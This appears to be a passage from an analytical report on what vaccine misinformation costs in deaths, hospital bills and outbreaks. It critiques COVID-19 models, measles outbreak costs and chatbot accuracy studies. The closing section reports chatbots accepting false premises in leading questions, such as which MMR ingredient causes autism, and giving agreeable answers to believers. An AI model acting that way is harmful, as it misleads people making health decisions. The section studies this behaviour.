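The model is a microsimulation, which follows a large number of imaginary individuals and uses probabilities to decide whether each one gets vaccinated, falls ill, goes to hospital or dies. Higgins and colleagues ran it once to represent 2021 as it happened and once with misinformation removed, then took the difference. An earlier conference abstract, *Cost of Vaccine Misinformation on the US Healthcare System*, reports that the simulation is based on the prevalence of misinformation and hesitancy by state and age group. The share of harm attributed to misinformation therefore comes from how many people held false beliefs and how many were hesitant, not from any measurement of how exposure to misinformation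 changes behavior.

Neither abstract gives a formula for combining the two. But three of the four modellers had already built a similar model for the Council of Canadian Academies' *Fault Lines* (2023), which explains each step. The US model probably works similarly.

### How the Canadian model sets the share

The Canadian model covers people aged 12 and over from March to November 2021. It uses an Abacus Data poll to estimate how much vaccine hesitancy to attribute to misinformation. In the poll, 7% of adults were reluctant to be vaccinated and another 7% refused, and the Council took each group to be about 2.1 million people. The poll found that 34% of the reluctant and 73% of the refusers agreed that COVID-19 was a hoax or exaggerated, which amounts to about 2.25 million people. This is close to the 2.35 million who get vaccinated in the model if nobody holds that belief. The Council also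 modelled a scenario in which everybody accepted vaccination, and one in which nobody believed that vaccines cause many problems "that are covered up", which more of the hesitant believed than the hoax claim.

By this method, the hoax belief accounts for 54% of hesitancy, and the belief in a cover-up for about 75%. These shares are high because the Council assumed that, without the belief, everyone who held it would have been vaccinated as soon as they were eligible. This assumption leaves out the second factor in the formula above, which matters in Canada too. Another survey that the Council cites found that 16% of respondents thought the severity of the pandemic was exaggerated, about twice the share of people who were both hesitant and in the Abacus poll's hoax group. If the two surveys are comparable, around half of those who thought so had no objection to the vaccine, and the formula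 gives 45% instead of 54%.

The wording of the poll is a bigger problem. "Hoax" and "exaggerated" are very different claims, and neither is about vaccines. A healthy 25-year-old who thought the danger was exaggerated may have been expressing an opinion about lockdowns.

The Council acknowledges that fear of needles, poor access and mistrust also cause hesitancy, and that it is hard to prove that misinformation does. It defends its assumption that misinformation causes hesitancy by citing experiments such as the one by Loomba and colleagues, and adds that there is no compelling evidence that hesitancy leads people to believe misinformation. But hardly anyone has tested for that, and a person who has already decided against a vaccine has an obvious motive to believe that its harms are being covered up.

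### Half the vaccinations, nearly all the deaths

The three Canadian scenarios produced these differences from what actually happened, with costs in Canadian dollars:

| Scenario | Extra people vaccinated | Cases avoided | Hospitalizations avoided | Deaths avoided | Hospital costs avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody believes in a hoax | 2.35 million | 198,000 | 13,000 | 2,800 | $299 million |
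| Nobody believes in a cover-up | 3.23 million | 230,000 | 16,000 | 2,900 | $372 million |
| Everyone accepts vaccination | 4.33 million | 263,000 | 18,000 | 3,000 | $387 million |
| Hoax scenario as a share of full acceptance | 54% | 75% | 72% | 93% | 77% |

The last row is odd because removing the hoax belief persuades about half of the hesitant, yet avoids 93% of the deaths that vaccinating all of them would avoid. The poll figures are national, so the people who hold this belief in the model should be spread fairly evenly across ages. The other half of the hesitant would then include many old people at high risk, and vaccinating them should save many more than 200 lives.

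The Council attributes this pattern to timing. In its scenarios, older people were vaccinated well before the autumn wave, and many doses were given much earlier than they were in reality. Timing probably does explain the pattern, but this also suggests that the scenarios sped up vaccination for people whose delay was unrelated to a hoax belief. Many of the 2,800 deaths would then be due to slow vaccination in general. If deaths rose in proportion to the number of people persuaded, the hoax belief would account for about 1,600 deaths.

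### Infections passed to others

The Canadian model does not count infections that refusers passed on. The Council writes that it "is not a transmission model." Each week has one infection risk for vaccinated people and another for unvaccinated people, and both stay the same in every scenario. Suppose that in one week 200 of every 100,000 unvaccinated people and 20 of every 100,000 vaccinated people catch the virus. Vaccinating another 10,000 people then prevents 18 cases among them that week. The model leaves their neighbors' risk unchanged, although in reality it would fall.

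The US model seems to have the same limit. Higgins and colleagues say they simulated vaccinations, cases, hospitalizations and deaths, but they mention no step in which one simulated person infects another.

If so, nearly all the deaths in both models are individual harm, because the people who died had acted on the false belief. The models provide no evidence for the part of the Berkeley example that depends on contagion. Counting contagion would raise the totals, perhaps by a lot. In the worked example, each added infection among the refusers came with 1.8 added infections among other people, although infections among vaccinated people would lead to fewer deaths.

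By contrast, someone other than the patient usually pays most of a hospital bill. Canadian taxpayers, including those who never believed the misinformation or caught the virus, paid most of the $299 million. This societal harm does not require contagion. The figure covers only hospital stays, not doctors' fees, lost wages or the wider costs to the economy.

### Too many deaths for the number of hospital stays

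The US and Canadian results should look roughly alike once population is out of the picture, since they describe the same disease in the same year. Here they are side by side, using the Canadian hoax scenario:

| | United States, 2021 | Canada, March to November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitalizations per 100 cases | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| Deaths per 100 cases | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Deaths per 100 hospitalizations | 68 | 22 |
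| Cost per hospitalization | US$30,000 | C$23,000 |

A ratio of 68 deaths to 100 hospitalizations is much too high. Two other US models estimated the deaths and hospitalizations that vaccines prevented. The ratio is about 15 to 100 in *Estimated Number of COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Prevented Among Vaccinated Persons* and 21 to 100 in Vilches, Moghadas and colleagues' *Estimating COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Following the US Vaccination Campaigns* (2022). For unvaccinated people, KFF's *Unvaccinated COVID patients cost the U.S. health system billions of dollars* puts preventable hospitalizations between June and November 2021 at 690,000. Jia and colleagues' 144,000 deaths cover almost the same months, so the ratio is again 21 to 100.

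Some people die of COVID-19 without going to hospital, particularly in nursing homes. But to bring the ratio down to 21 deaths per 100 admissions, about 31,000 of the 45,000 people would have had to die outside hospital, which is hard to believe. Higgins and colleagues may instead have counted patients as hospitalized only if they survived, but adding all the deaths to the hospitalizations would still leave 41 deaths per 100 admissions. The ratio would also be higher if the misinformed were disproportionately old, though older people also got their shots first in the Canadian model, and its ratio was 22.

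The modellers most likely took hospitalizations and deaths from separate sources, and the hospital data were less complete. Case reports often leave out whether a patient was later admitted, while deaths are harder to miss. The comparison with Canada fits this explanation, since the US model has less than half as many hospitalizations per case but somewhat more deaths. If so, the death estimate could be about right and the $2 billion estimate much too low. At 15 to 21 deaths per 100 admissions, 45,000 deaths would imply roughly 210,000 to 310,000 hospitalizations, which would cost $4 to $6 billion at KFF's average of $20,000 each.

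The death estimate could also be wrong, in which case 66,000 hospitalizations would go with only 10,000 to 14,000 deaths. Comparing the estimates with all preventable harm in the second half of 2021 doesn't show which one is wrong. The 45,000 deaths are 31% of Jia and colleagues' total up to early December, just above the top of the Johns Hopkins range, while the 66,000 hospitalizations are 10% of KFF's total, well inside it. Misinformation can hardly have caused a share of deaths three times as large as its share of hospitalizations.

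The published ranges do not account for the ratio, because even the lowest figure for deaths and the highest for hospitalizations give 56 deaths for every 100 hospitalizations. Until someone explains this, anyone using these numbers in a harm score should treat the deaths and the hospital costs as separate, doubtful estimates, without assuming that one supports the other.

### Why the Twitter estimate is so much smaller

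Higgins and colleagues' figure of 45,000 deaths is more than 5,000 times the eight deaths that the published Twitter study attributes to antivaccine tweets. A rough calculation shows that the difference comes from both the number of refusals and the death rate. The Johns Hopkins figures imply that about 40 million Americans had chosen not to be vaccinated. If 144,000 of them died preventable deaths by early December 2021, the risk was about 360 per 100,000. At that rate, 45,000 deaths would correspond to about 12.5 million people refusing because of misinformation. The Twitter study counts 14,000 refusals, about 900 times fewer. It also follows those people only until early August, before most of the Delta wave, and uses a death rate of 57 per 100,000, about six times lower.

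The difference in dates explains the factor of six. Part of the factor of 900 comes from the Twitter study's formula, which probably omits most of the effect of people staying unwilling. The study's simulation without tweets gives 980,000 lost vaccinations, which reduces the gap in the number of people to a factor of about 13.

The remaining difference is mostly that the researchers asked different questions. The Twitter researchers tried to estimate how many people turned against the vaccine over six months because of tweets. Higgins and colleagues started from everyone who held a false belief in 2021, wherever it came from. Someone who had distrusted vaccines since the 1990s and first heard the microchip claim from a relative would add nothing to the Twitter estimate, but could count in full in a model that treats belief as the cause of refusal.

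## Hospitals, economies and outbreaks: does the damage prolong the crisis?

The models of deaths and hospital bills mostly count only the harm to people who refused the vaccine. In the Berkeley example, the extra patients also strain hospitals, other people lose money, and the pandemic lasts longer. Researchers have studied crowded hospitals closely, but they know much less about the wider economic losses and hardly anything about whether refusal prolonged the pandemic.

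### Deaths in crowded hospitals

In November 2021 the CDC published *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (French, Hulse and colleagues, 2021), an analysis by a task force at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It compared how full intensive care units (ICUs) were with the number of excess deaths two, four and six weeks later. Excess deaths are deaths from any cause above the number expected for the time of year. In data from July 2020 to July 2021, more excess deaths followed when ICUs were fuller. The task force's model predicted about 12,000 additional deaths within two weeks if ICUs nationwide reached 75% of capacity (95% confidence interval 8,600 to 17,300), and 80,000 if they passed 100% (53,600 to 132,800).

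These figures include deaths from COVID-19 itself, so they don't estimate how many people died from overcrowding. A patient who enters intensive care today and dies in two weeks raises occupancy now and excess deaths later, even if the hospital has spare beds and gives perfect care. French and colleagues accept that occupancy doesn't directly cause the deaths, and treat it as a marker of wider problems such as reduced services and people's reluctance to seek care. They also take the steep curve as a sign that harm grows exponentially as hospitals fill, although regression models of this type normally assume an exponential curve from the start.

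Comparing COVID-19 patients in hospitals under different amounts of strain is a better way to isolate its effect. ACP Hospitalist's *One in five COVID-19 deaths during delta wave* (2024) summarizes a study that did this for 620 US hospitals between July and November 2021, when any American adult could get a vaccine. The researchers gave each hospital a surge index, which measured its COVID-19 caseload relative to its number of beds and gave sicker patients more weight. On average 15.3% of patients died, and the risk rose by about 5.5 percentage points for each unit on a logarithmic scale of the index. The researchers attributed 7,375 deaths (5,936 to 8,813), or one in five, to strain. They found no difference in the effect between small hospitals with a single ICU and large ones with the most advanced equipment.

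Kadri and colleagues had tied a slightly larger share of COVID-19 deaths, one in four, to hospitalization surges earlier in the pandemic. According to RT Magazine's *Hospitalization surges tied to 1 in 4 COVID-19 deaths*, the effect appeared on ordinary wards as well as in intensive care and among patients on ventilators.

Because the index gives more weight to severely ill patients, a hospital that receives sicker people will have a higher index and more deaths, unless the researchers fully adjusted for how ill each patient was. The same problem affects comparisons over time. In *Seasonal COVID-19 surge related hospital volumes and case fatality rates*, a study of one large US health system, the odds of death were 2.64 times as high during the winter surge of 2020 as just before it, and then fell back. Crowding could explain this, but so could sicker patients. The estimate is also imprecise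 (1.46 to 5.27) because only 536 of the 7,388 patients came before the surge.

The Japanese study *Increased national critical care demands were associated with a higher mortality* covered 8,327 COVID-19 patients on ventilators in 264 centers, 24% of whom died. Patients were more likely to die when the country had more critically ill patients, but not when it had more new cases. This fits a shortage of intensive care better than a more dangerous phase of the epidemic, because in such a phase new cases should also have predicted deaths.

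These studies measure crowding from any cause, but during the Delta wave much of it was due to people being unvaccinated. In the model by Bubar and colleagues, the 42% of people who were unvaccinated accounted for 89% of Delta admissions. In Kentucky, more than 90% of ICU beds were occupied by mid-September 2021 (Fry and Rapp, 2021, *COVID deaths are up 40%*). Strain is therefore a clear example of compounding, because one unvaccinated patient's admission slightly raises the risk for everyone else on the ward.

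But most of the other patients on a COVID-19 ward were also unvaccinated, so adding all 7,375 strain deaths to Jia and colleagues' estimate of preventable deaths would count some people twice. Their estimate already includes unvaccinated patients who died because their hospital was short of nurses. The additional harm is to vaccinated patients. If they made up 11% of the strain deaths, as they did of admissions in Bubar and colleagues' model, there would be about 800 such deaths in those 620 hospitals.

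Misinformation's share of the crowding is harder to estimate. In the Canadian model described in the last section, the scenario without the hoax belief had 3,500 fewer ICU visits between March and November 2021, according to ScienceUpFirst's *The cost of misinformation*. That averages about 13 a day across Canada, but the average understates the strain at the peaks, because admissions came in waves that hit some provinces far harder than others. The number also depends on the model's doubtful assumption that everyone who held the belief would otherwise have been vaccinated promptly.

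### Patients with other illnesses

Patients who came to hospital for something other than COVID-19 are the clearest bystanders. *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions* examines five common conditions in 146 hospitals in Ontario and 89 in Alberta. It also uses a surge index, which ranged from 0.07 in Alberta in June 2020 to 7.30 in September 2021. Patients without COVID-19 were no more likely to die within 30 days when their hospital was busier, and they stayed no longer, but deaths among COVID-19 patients rose significantly with the index.

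*Association Between the COVID-19 Pandemic and Insurance-Based Disparities in Mortality* compared the change in deaths after major surgery between US hospitals with different numbers of COVID-19 patients in spring 2020. The odds of death rose 38% more (24% to 53%) in the hospitals with the heaviest COVID-19 load than in those with a light one. The difference was 59% for urgent operations and 40% for emergencies, with no clear difference for elective surgery. A 38% increase in the odds would raise a 2% risk of death to about 2.7%.

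The two results can both be right. Spring 2020 was chaotic, with a new disease and shortages of protective equipment, while the Canadian data run through later waves, when hospitals had learned to protect their other services. The Canadian result is more relevant because it is closer in time to vaccine refusal, and it is reassuring. But it covers only people who were admitted to hospital. It leaves out patients whose cancer operations were postponed and people with chest pains who stayed at home.

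French and colleagues report that hospitals under extreme pressure moved to "crisis standards of care", which put the immediate needs of large groups ahead of the best outcome for each patient. Many hospitals suspended preventive and elective procedures, and some people's illnesses progressed as a result. French and colleagues also cite falls in US emergency visits between March and May 2020 of 23% for heart attacks, 20% for strokes and 10% for diabetic emergencies. The number of people having strokes is unlikely to have fallen by a fifth, so many must have gone without treatment.

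All of that happened months before anyone could refuse a vaccine, and fear of infection, rather than a lack of beds, probably kept many of those people away. It shows that a pandemic can disrupt other care on a large scale, but not how much refusal contributed to the disruption in late 2021. To measure that, researchers would need to count the operations that hospitals postponed in the Delta wave and estimate how many would have gone ahead with fewer unvaccinated patients. Delayed care is a plausible secondary harm of refusal, but there is no reliable estimate of its size.

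### Fifty to 300 million dollars a day

KFF estimated that 690,000 preventable hospitalizations between June and November 2021 cost $13.8 billion, at about $20,000 each. An earlier version covered only June and July and found more than 100,000 hospitalizations costing $2.3 billion. As Above the Law noted at the time, patients would pay only a small share of this directly. Together, the two estimates imply that Delta raised the cost from a little over $1 billion a month in early summer to nearly $3 billion a month from August.

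The most repeated figure for misinformation itself is $50 million to $300 million a day. It comes from a short 2021 brief by Bruns, Hosangadi, Trotochaud and Sell, which appears among the center's publications in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Addressing Health-Related Misinformation and Disinformation*. According to Epidemiology Monitor, the calculation has two steps. The center first estimated that people's choice not to be vaccinated had caused at least $1 billion of harm a day in the United States since vaccines became widely available in May 2021. It then multiplied this by its assumed 5% to 30% share for misinformation and disinformation:

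- 5% × $1 billion = $50 million a day
- 30% × $1 billion = $300 million a day

The range therefore comes from one assumption about the attributable share and doesn't account for uncertainty in the $1 billion. The center's estimate that 2 to 12 million people were unvaccinated because of false information uses the same percentages, so neither figure is independent evidence for the other.

Most of the $1 billion a day is not money that anybody spent. Public Citizen, a US advocacy group, says it includes hospital costs, the value of lives lost, and long-term health care. KFF's estimate of $13.8 billion in hospital costs over six months is about $75 million a day, so the other $925 million or so must be nearly all lost lives and long-term care. Applying the 5% to 30% to hospital costs alone gives roughly $4 million to $23 million a day. Higgins and colleagues' estimate of $2 billion for 2021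 averages $5.5 million a day, near the bottom of that range.

The result depends most on the value put on a life. The 144,000 preventable deaths that Jia and colleagues estimate up to early December 2021 average about 760 a day. US agencies commonly value a statistical life at around $10 million, which would put the cost of the deaths alone at $7.6 billion a day, so "at least" $1 billion is a very cautious starting point. Misinformation's cost to hospitals alone would be much lower than $50 million to $300 million, and its total cost with lives included at the usual value would be much higher.

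Expressing deaths in dollars also obscures who bore the harm. Insurers and taxpayers paid most of the hospital costs, but most of the people who died had refused the vaccine. Most of the $50 million to $300 million is therefore individual harm, although it sounds like a cost to the whole country.

People who reuse the figures tend to leave out the assumption. *Vaccine Misinformation and the First Amendment* starts from the top of the range, "as many as 12 million" people, and derives 1,200 additional hospitalizations and 300 deaths a day. It compares the deaths to five full 747s crashing every week. The bottom of the range would give 50 deaths a day, or less than one 747 a week.

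### Did refusal make the pandemic longer?

There is little direct evidence on whether vaccine refusal prolonged the crisis, because no one could observe how long restrictions, waves of infection or the economic recovery would have lasted with higher uptake. Comparing places with high and low uptake is a poor substitute. Voters who distrust vaccines may also elect a governor who lifts restrictions early, so restrictions could be shorter where uptake is low even if refusal tends to prolong them.

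Other causes also kept the pandemic going. Delta was already circulating in India in late 2020, before vaccination began there, so vaccine refusal cannot explain its origin. Vaccine immunity against infection waned within months, which would have allowed new waves even if everyone had accepted the first doses. In much of the world, people went unvaccinated through 2021 because no doses were available. Under Bubar and colleagues' assumptions about Omicron, no level of vaccine coverage would have stopped it. Since Omicron spread everywhere in early 2022, it is hard to see how higher uptake in countries with plenty of vaccine could have ended the pandemic much before then.

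Refusal could more easily have lengthened the time that hospitals were overloaded. This can happen even when lower coverage shortens the epidemic itself, as it did in the worked example on epidemic theory. In that example, about 1,410 of the town's 100,000 people are infected at the peak if coverage is 70%, and 2,760 if it is 64%. Suppose the hospitals can cope with up to 1,500 people infected at once. They cope throughout at 70% coverage, but are over the limit for about 40 days at 64%. A government that kept restrictions until the hospitals recovered would keep them for weeks longer because of the 6,000 refusals.

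The US record from autumn 2021 fits this pattern. By 25 October, adult ICUs nationwide had been more than 75% full for at least 12 weeks, according to French and colleagues. Unvaccinated people made up most of the COVID-19 admissions, and vaccination still worked well against severe disease. Refusal plausibly added weeks to this crisis, but nobody has measured how many. Without that measurement, nobody can say how much lost income refusal caused either, because businesses lost customers to restrictions, to people's own caution and to the virus itself.

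### Measles returns

Measles provides a more direct test of whether falling vaccination makes a disease last longer, because health authorities measure how long it circulates. A country loses its measles elimination status if the same strain circulates continuously for 12 months or more. The United States had held the status since 2000. The Pan American Health Organization withdrew it on 17 November 2026, a year after Canada lost its own (Parkinson, 2026, *Measles Update*). To regain it, the United States must go at least 12 months without endemic transmission.

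Measles cases rose much faster than the share of unvaccinated children. The share of kindergartners without their MMR shots rose by a little over half, from 4.8% in the 2019–2020 school year to 7.6% six years later. There were 2,289 confirmed cases in 2025 and 6,943 in 2026 by 3 December, the most in any year since 1991. Epidemic theory predicts this pattern when immunity falls below the critical level in some communities. Outbreaks accounted for 95% of the 2026 cases, and about a fifth of the cases came from outbreaks that had begun the year before.

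The first big outbreak was in Texas, where more than 760 people fell ill in 2025 and two children died, according to Nautilus. State officials declared it over that August. By late January 2026, South Carolina's outbreak had grown larger, with 789 cases, according to news reports cited in *As measles outbreaks grow, the economic cost of anti-vaccine misinformation* (Field, 2026). It eventually reached nearly 1,000 cases.

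Pennsylvania's measles outbreak began in late April 2026 and became the largest and deadliest in the country in more than 30 years, according to McPhillips (2026) in *One US measles outbreak is proving particularly deadly. Here's why*. On 4 November the Pennsylvania Department of Health (2026) reported 1,467 cases and six deaths. Three weeks later there were 1,679 cases in 46 counties and nine deaths, as Thrasher (2026) reported in *Pennsylvania measles cases reach 1,679 across 46 counties*. Before this outbreak, the state had gone 35 years without recording a measles death.

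Pennsylvania's nine deaths in 1,679 cases is about five per 1,000. State health departments elsewhere have counted at least six deaths among about 5,300 cases, or about one per 1,000. Pennsylvania may have had more vulnerable patients, or many mild cases there may never have reached a doctor, which would make the disease look deadlier than it was. Definitions add to the uncertainty. The CDC lists 12 measles deaths nationwide in 2026, while the states count at least 15, and Parkinson reports that officials are still working on a standard definition.

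Nationally, about 97% of measles patients were unvaccinated or had unknown vaccination status, according to CDC figures in Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026). Around 200 vaccinated people also caught measles. Not all the unvaccinated had refused the vaccine, because they include babies. All nine people who died in Pennsylvania were either unvaccinated or too young for the vaccine, state officials said in Inquisitr's *Pennsylvania health department confirms 9th measles-linked death* (2026). One of the first two was an infant, as Hurley (2026) reported in *Infant reported among 2 measles-associated deaths in Pennsylvania*. Wisconsin's four deaths include one from congenital measles, which a baby catches before birth. Because babies cannot refuse a vaccine, these deaths are a clearer example of societal harm than most of the deaths in the COVID-19 models.

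The measles outbreaks support the claim that lower vaccination coverage can keep a disease circulating, but it would be a mistake to scale them up to a pandemic. Most people are already immune to measles, and two doses of a well-tested vaccine are 97% effective against it. The vaccines in a pandemic may be new and protect less well against infection, as the COVID-19 vaccines did after Omicron. Measles also puts far fewer people in hospital. It hospitalized 775 Americans in the first 11 months of 2026, compared with KFF's figure of 690,000 preventable COVID-19 admissions in six months of 2021, so these outbreaks can't show what happens when a disease overwhelms hospitals.

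A slower public health response would also prolong an outbreak, even if the number of people refusing vaccines stayed the same. The Common Health Coalition's *More Illness, Greater Cost Spotlight Brief* argues that a well-funded response can contain an outbreak early, and that layoffs and funding cuts left gaps in the response in Texas.

### What an outbreak costs

Measles outbreaks are expensive even though few patients need hospital care, because health workers must trace contacts, test them, arrange quarantine and run vaccination clinics. Yale researchers modelled the national cost in 2025 for the Common Health Coalition. *Pennsylvania's growing costs to contain measles outbreak* (D'Onofrio and Bettelheim, 2026) reports later estimates for Pennsylvania from a Johns Hopkins tool. The table compares the national and Pennsylvania estimates.

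| | United States, 2025 | Pennsylvania, 2026 (to mid-November) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 2,181 | about 1,560 |
| Public spending on the response | $158.9 million | $16.9 million |
| Medical care | $7.2 million | $0.6 million |
| Lost work and productivity | $78.1 million | $7.5 million |
| Total per case | $112,000 | $16,000 |

In both columns, medical care is only 2% or 3% of the total. The rest falls largely on taxpayers, employers and families in quarantine, many of whom had vaccinated their children. In the Johns Hopkins estimate for COVID-19, by contrast, the value of the refusers' own lives probably made up most of the cost. But neither measles estimate includes a value for lives lost, and the 2025 model also leaves out lasting brain damage, which the Coalition says can cost society more than $2.5 million per patient over a lifetime.

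The cost per case is seven times higher in the national estimate than in Pennsylvania's. This may be partly because a health department that already has a contact-tracing team can add another family to its list fairly cheaply, while a town with three cases pays for the whole response. But both columns come from models, and Pennsylvania's health department has only just begun developing a way to track what it spends. The estimate for Pennsylvania's medical costs looks too low. If 11% of patients there went to hospital, as they did nationally, that would be about 170 people, and $555,000 would cover only $3,200 for each of them even if nobody else needed treatment.

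The 6,943 American cases in 2026 would have cost between about $110 million and $780 million, depending on which cost per case is right. The Yale researchers also projected that if MMR coverage fell by one percentage point a year, there would be more than 17,000 cases a year by 2030, at an annual cost of $1.5 billion (range $0.9 billion to $2.9 billion). Cases had already reached 40% of that level by December 2026.

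### Why the patients were unvaccinated

Official case counts record whether a patient had been vaccinated, but not what the patient or the parents believed. Journalists and officials usually offer a general explanation instead. D'Onofrio and Bettelheim, for example, write that skepticism and distrust are fueling low vaccination rates in Pennsylvania. That is probably true, but people can be distrustful without believing a false claim, and some families may have missed shots for practical reasons.

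Coverage was falling long before the CDC changed its web page on vaccines and autism in November 2025, which rules out the popular explanation that the change caused the fall. Most children who started kindergarten that autumn had been due their first MMR dose in about 2021, during the pandemic, when families were missing routine appointments. Part of the gap may therefore be doses they missed then and never caught up on.

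Researchers at Johns Hopkins surveyed more than 2,900 American adults about the MMR vaccine and where they got their news. The study received funding from Merck, which makes an MMR vaccine. People who used far-right outlets were more than twice as likely to be hesitant, and those who relied on doctors were the least likely, according to Nautilus. A survey of attitudes can't show who caught measles, and people may have chosen an outlet because they already shared its views.

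The diphtheria death in Palermo is the only case here with a specific false belief on record, and even that record comes from press reports. The other usual explanations for not vaccinating are weak in this case. Tavares points out that the family had access to vaccination, and that diphtheria vaccination is compulsory in Italy, which extended its list of mandatory childhood vaccines to ten in 2017 and penalizes parents who don't comply. The belief seems to have been strong enough to keep four children unvaccinated for years despite the law.

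A death like this shows that a false claim can lead to a fatal infection, but not how often it does. To find out, someone would have to count the families who hold the same belief but vaccinate anyway, as about two thirds of the American parents who lean towards the autism claim do, and the unvaccinated children who are never exposed to the bacterium. Those families don't appear in the news. The account of the Palermo case is also incomplete, because Tavares does not know what chances health workers had to talk to the parents before the girl fell ill, or whether they missed any.

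## AI systems as a source and a corrective of false vaccine claims

Most of the false claims described so far reached people through newspapers, social media, relatives or an official website. The Berkeley example has a newer source, an AI model. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce plausible replies to what users type. Vaccines are well covered, so a plausible reply about them is usually true, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

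### Three routes

A model can give a wrong answer without anyone intending to mislead. A mother might ask how many doses of HPV vaccine her unvaccinated 16-year-old needs and be told two instead of three. She may have no way of noticing the error.

A person can also use a model to make false claims on purpose, such as a hundred versions of a rumor or a fake video of a doctor. The harm then falls on the people who see them, so it depends on whether the claims reach an audience.

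Models also repeat falsehoods that other people supply. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and the search may turn up a false page. The falsehood can also be in the question. Someone who asks which ingredient in the MMR vaccine causes autism has assumed that one does, and a model may accept the assumption and name one. The CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism has made this problem harder to avoid. Trusting government health sites is normally sensible, but a model that does so could now repeat the suggestion of a link and cite the CDC as its source.

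### How often chatbots get vaccine questions wrong

In *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, Chen, Wass and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in English, Spanish and Chinese with 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines. They published the results in June 2026, but the newest models they tested came out in the first half of 2025 and have since been replaced. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers across all languages and prompting styles. RSV is respiratory syncytial virus, which causes lung infections.

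| Model | All questions | Myths | Dosing and recommendations | RSV vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10 | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 4 | 13 | 12 |
| GPT-4.5 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| Grok-3 | 14 | 6 | 16 | 13 |
| GPT-4 | 14 | 5 | 16 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15 | 3 | 17 | 15 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 6 | 17 | 19 |
| Reka Core | 16 | 7 | 20 | 22 |
| GLM-4 | 18 | 9 | 22 | 25 |
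| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19 | 10 | 21 | 16 |
| Yi-Lightning | 21 | 14 | 24 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22 | 12 | 28 | 33 |

Every model did better on myths than on dosing. This matters for the Berkeley example, because a wrong answer about a myth could put somebody off a vaccine, whereas most wrong answers about dosing would not. Chen and colleagues also examined 150 wrong answers. About half were too general to fit the vaccine in question, and most of the rest got a rule wrong, such as the interval between doses or the age group. In one case a model failed to recognize that pregnant women should not have a particular live vaccine, a mistake that could hurt the person who asked but wouldn't start a vaccine scare.

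GPT-4 got 39% of the RSV questions wrong, compared with 14% of questions overall. Regulators first approved RSV vaccines in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, so the model had probably learned very little about them. A pandemic vaccine would be new to every model, so error rates could be highest in the first months, when people's opinions also seem easiest to shift. A model can search the web for recent guidance, but its answer then depends on what it finds.

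The models made more mistakes in Chinese (20%) and Spanish (16%) than in English (14%), although the questions differed between languages. On 100 matched questions, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did about equally well in all three languages. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 88% of the questions correctly in English but fewer than half in Chinese. Its low score in Chinese seems to reflect a problem with the answer format more than a lack of information about vaccines.

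Picking the right option from a list is also easier than answering a worried parent's leading question. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". That figure covers medical questions in general, so it is not an error rate for vaccine questions.

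Chatbots built for a single vaccine seem to do well. *Japanese AI Agent System on Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* (2026) reports that its chatbot averaged 4.90 out of 5 for factual accuracy across 139 answers. But only three volunteers wrote the test conversations, and a language model scored the answers. Human experts who checked the scores mostly agreed with them.

### Falsehoods from the web and from the user

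Tests of the third route have mostly used subjects other than vaccines. In August 2026 the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) described asking several models about fake images and false claims circulating online. More than one replied with misinformation, both before and after the charity published its fact check. This suggests that a correction on the web doesn't reliably reach people who ask a chatbot.

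The same month, Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than ordinary search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. There seems to be no published error rate for these summaries on vaccine questions. This gap is serious because someone who searches for a vaccine's side effects may see a summary without choosing to consult an AI model.

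dpa-AFX's *KFF Poll Finds AI Health Chatbot Users More Likely To Believe Vaccine* (2026) reports that people who often ask chatbots for health advice are more likely to believe vaccine myths. The Chinese-language newspaper report 星島日報's *美國KFF民調* (2026) adds that the link holds after adjustment for demographic differences. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the models got only 7% of myth questions wrong on average, so chatbots seem unlikely to be teaching people the myths on a large scale. One possible explanation for the link is that people who distrust doctors are more inclined to ask a chatbot instead. Another is that believers ask leading questions and get agreeable answers, which a multiple-choice test would not detect.

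### Trials of chatbots that argue for vaccination

An earlier section mentioned a trial in which public health materials had a more lasting effect on parents than a chatbot, though neither led to more vaccinations (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025, *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*). In March and April 2025, the researchers assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada to one of four groups. One group read their government's HPV materials for at least three minutes. Two groups talked with GPT-4o for at least as long; it wrote in its usual style for one group and kept to short, conversational messages for the other. The fourth group received neither the materials nor a chatbot conversation.

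Reading the materials raised parents' willingness to vaccinate their child by 0.53 standard deviations compared with parents who got nothing. The usual chatbot raised it by 0.48 and the conversational one by 0.33. After 45 days, the materials still had an effect of 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28), but neither chatbot had a detectable effect.

The chatbot did no better than the printed materials, even though the researchers had told it each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. The usual chatbot produced about 820 words per session and the parents typed about 63, so many of these conversations must have felt much like reading a leaflet. About 19% of parents in the chatbot groups never answered the question about their intentions afterwards, compared with 13% of those given the materials. If the parents who left the chatbot groups did so because the chatbot annoyed them, it did even less good than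 the results show.

Reassuring parents about the HPV vaccine also did not increase their intentions to vaccinate against influenza or COVID-19. In the experiment with the CDC's revised statement, doubt about infant vaccines seemed to spread to vaccination in general. The two studies differ too much to support a firm conclusion, but doubt about one vaccine may spread to others more easily than confidence does.

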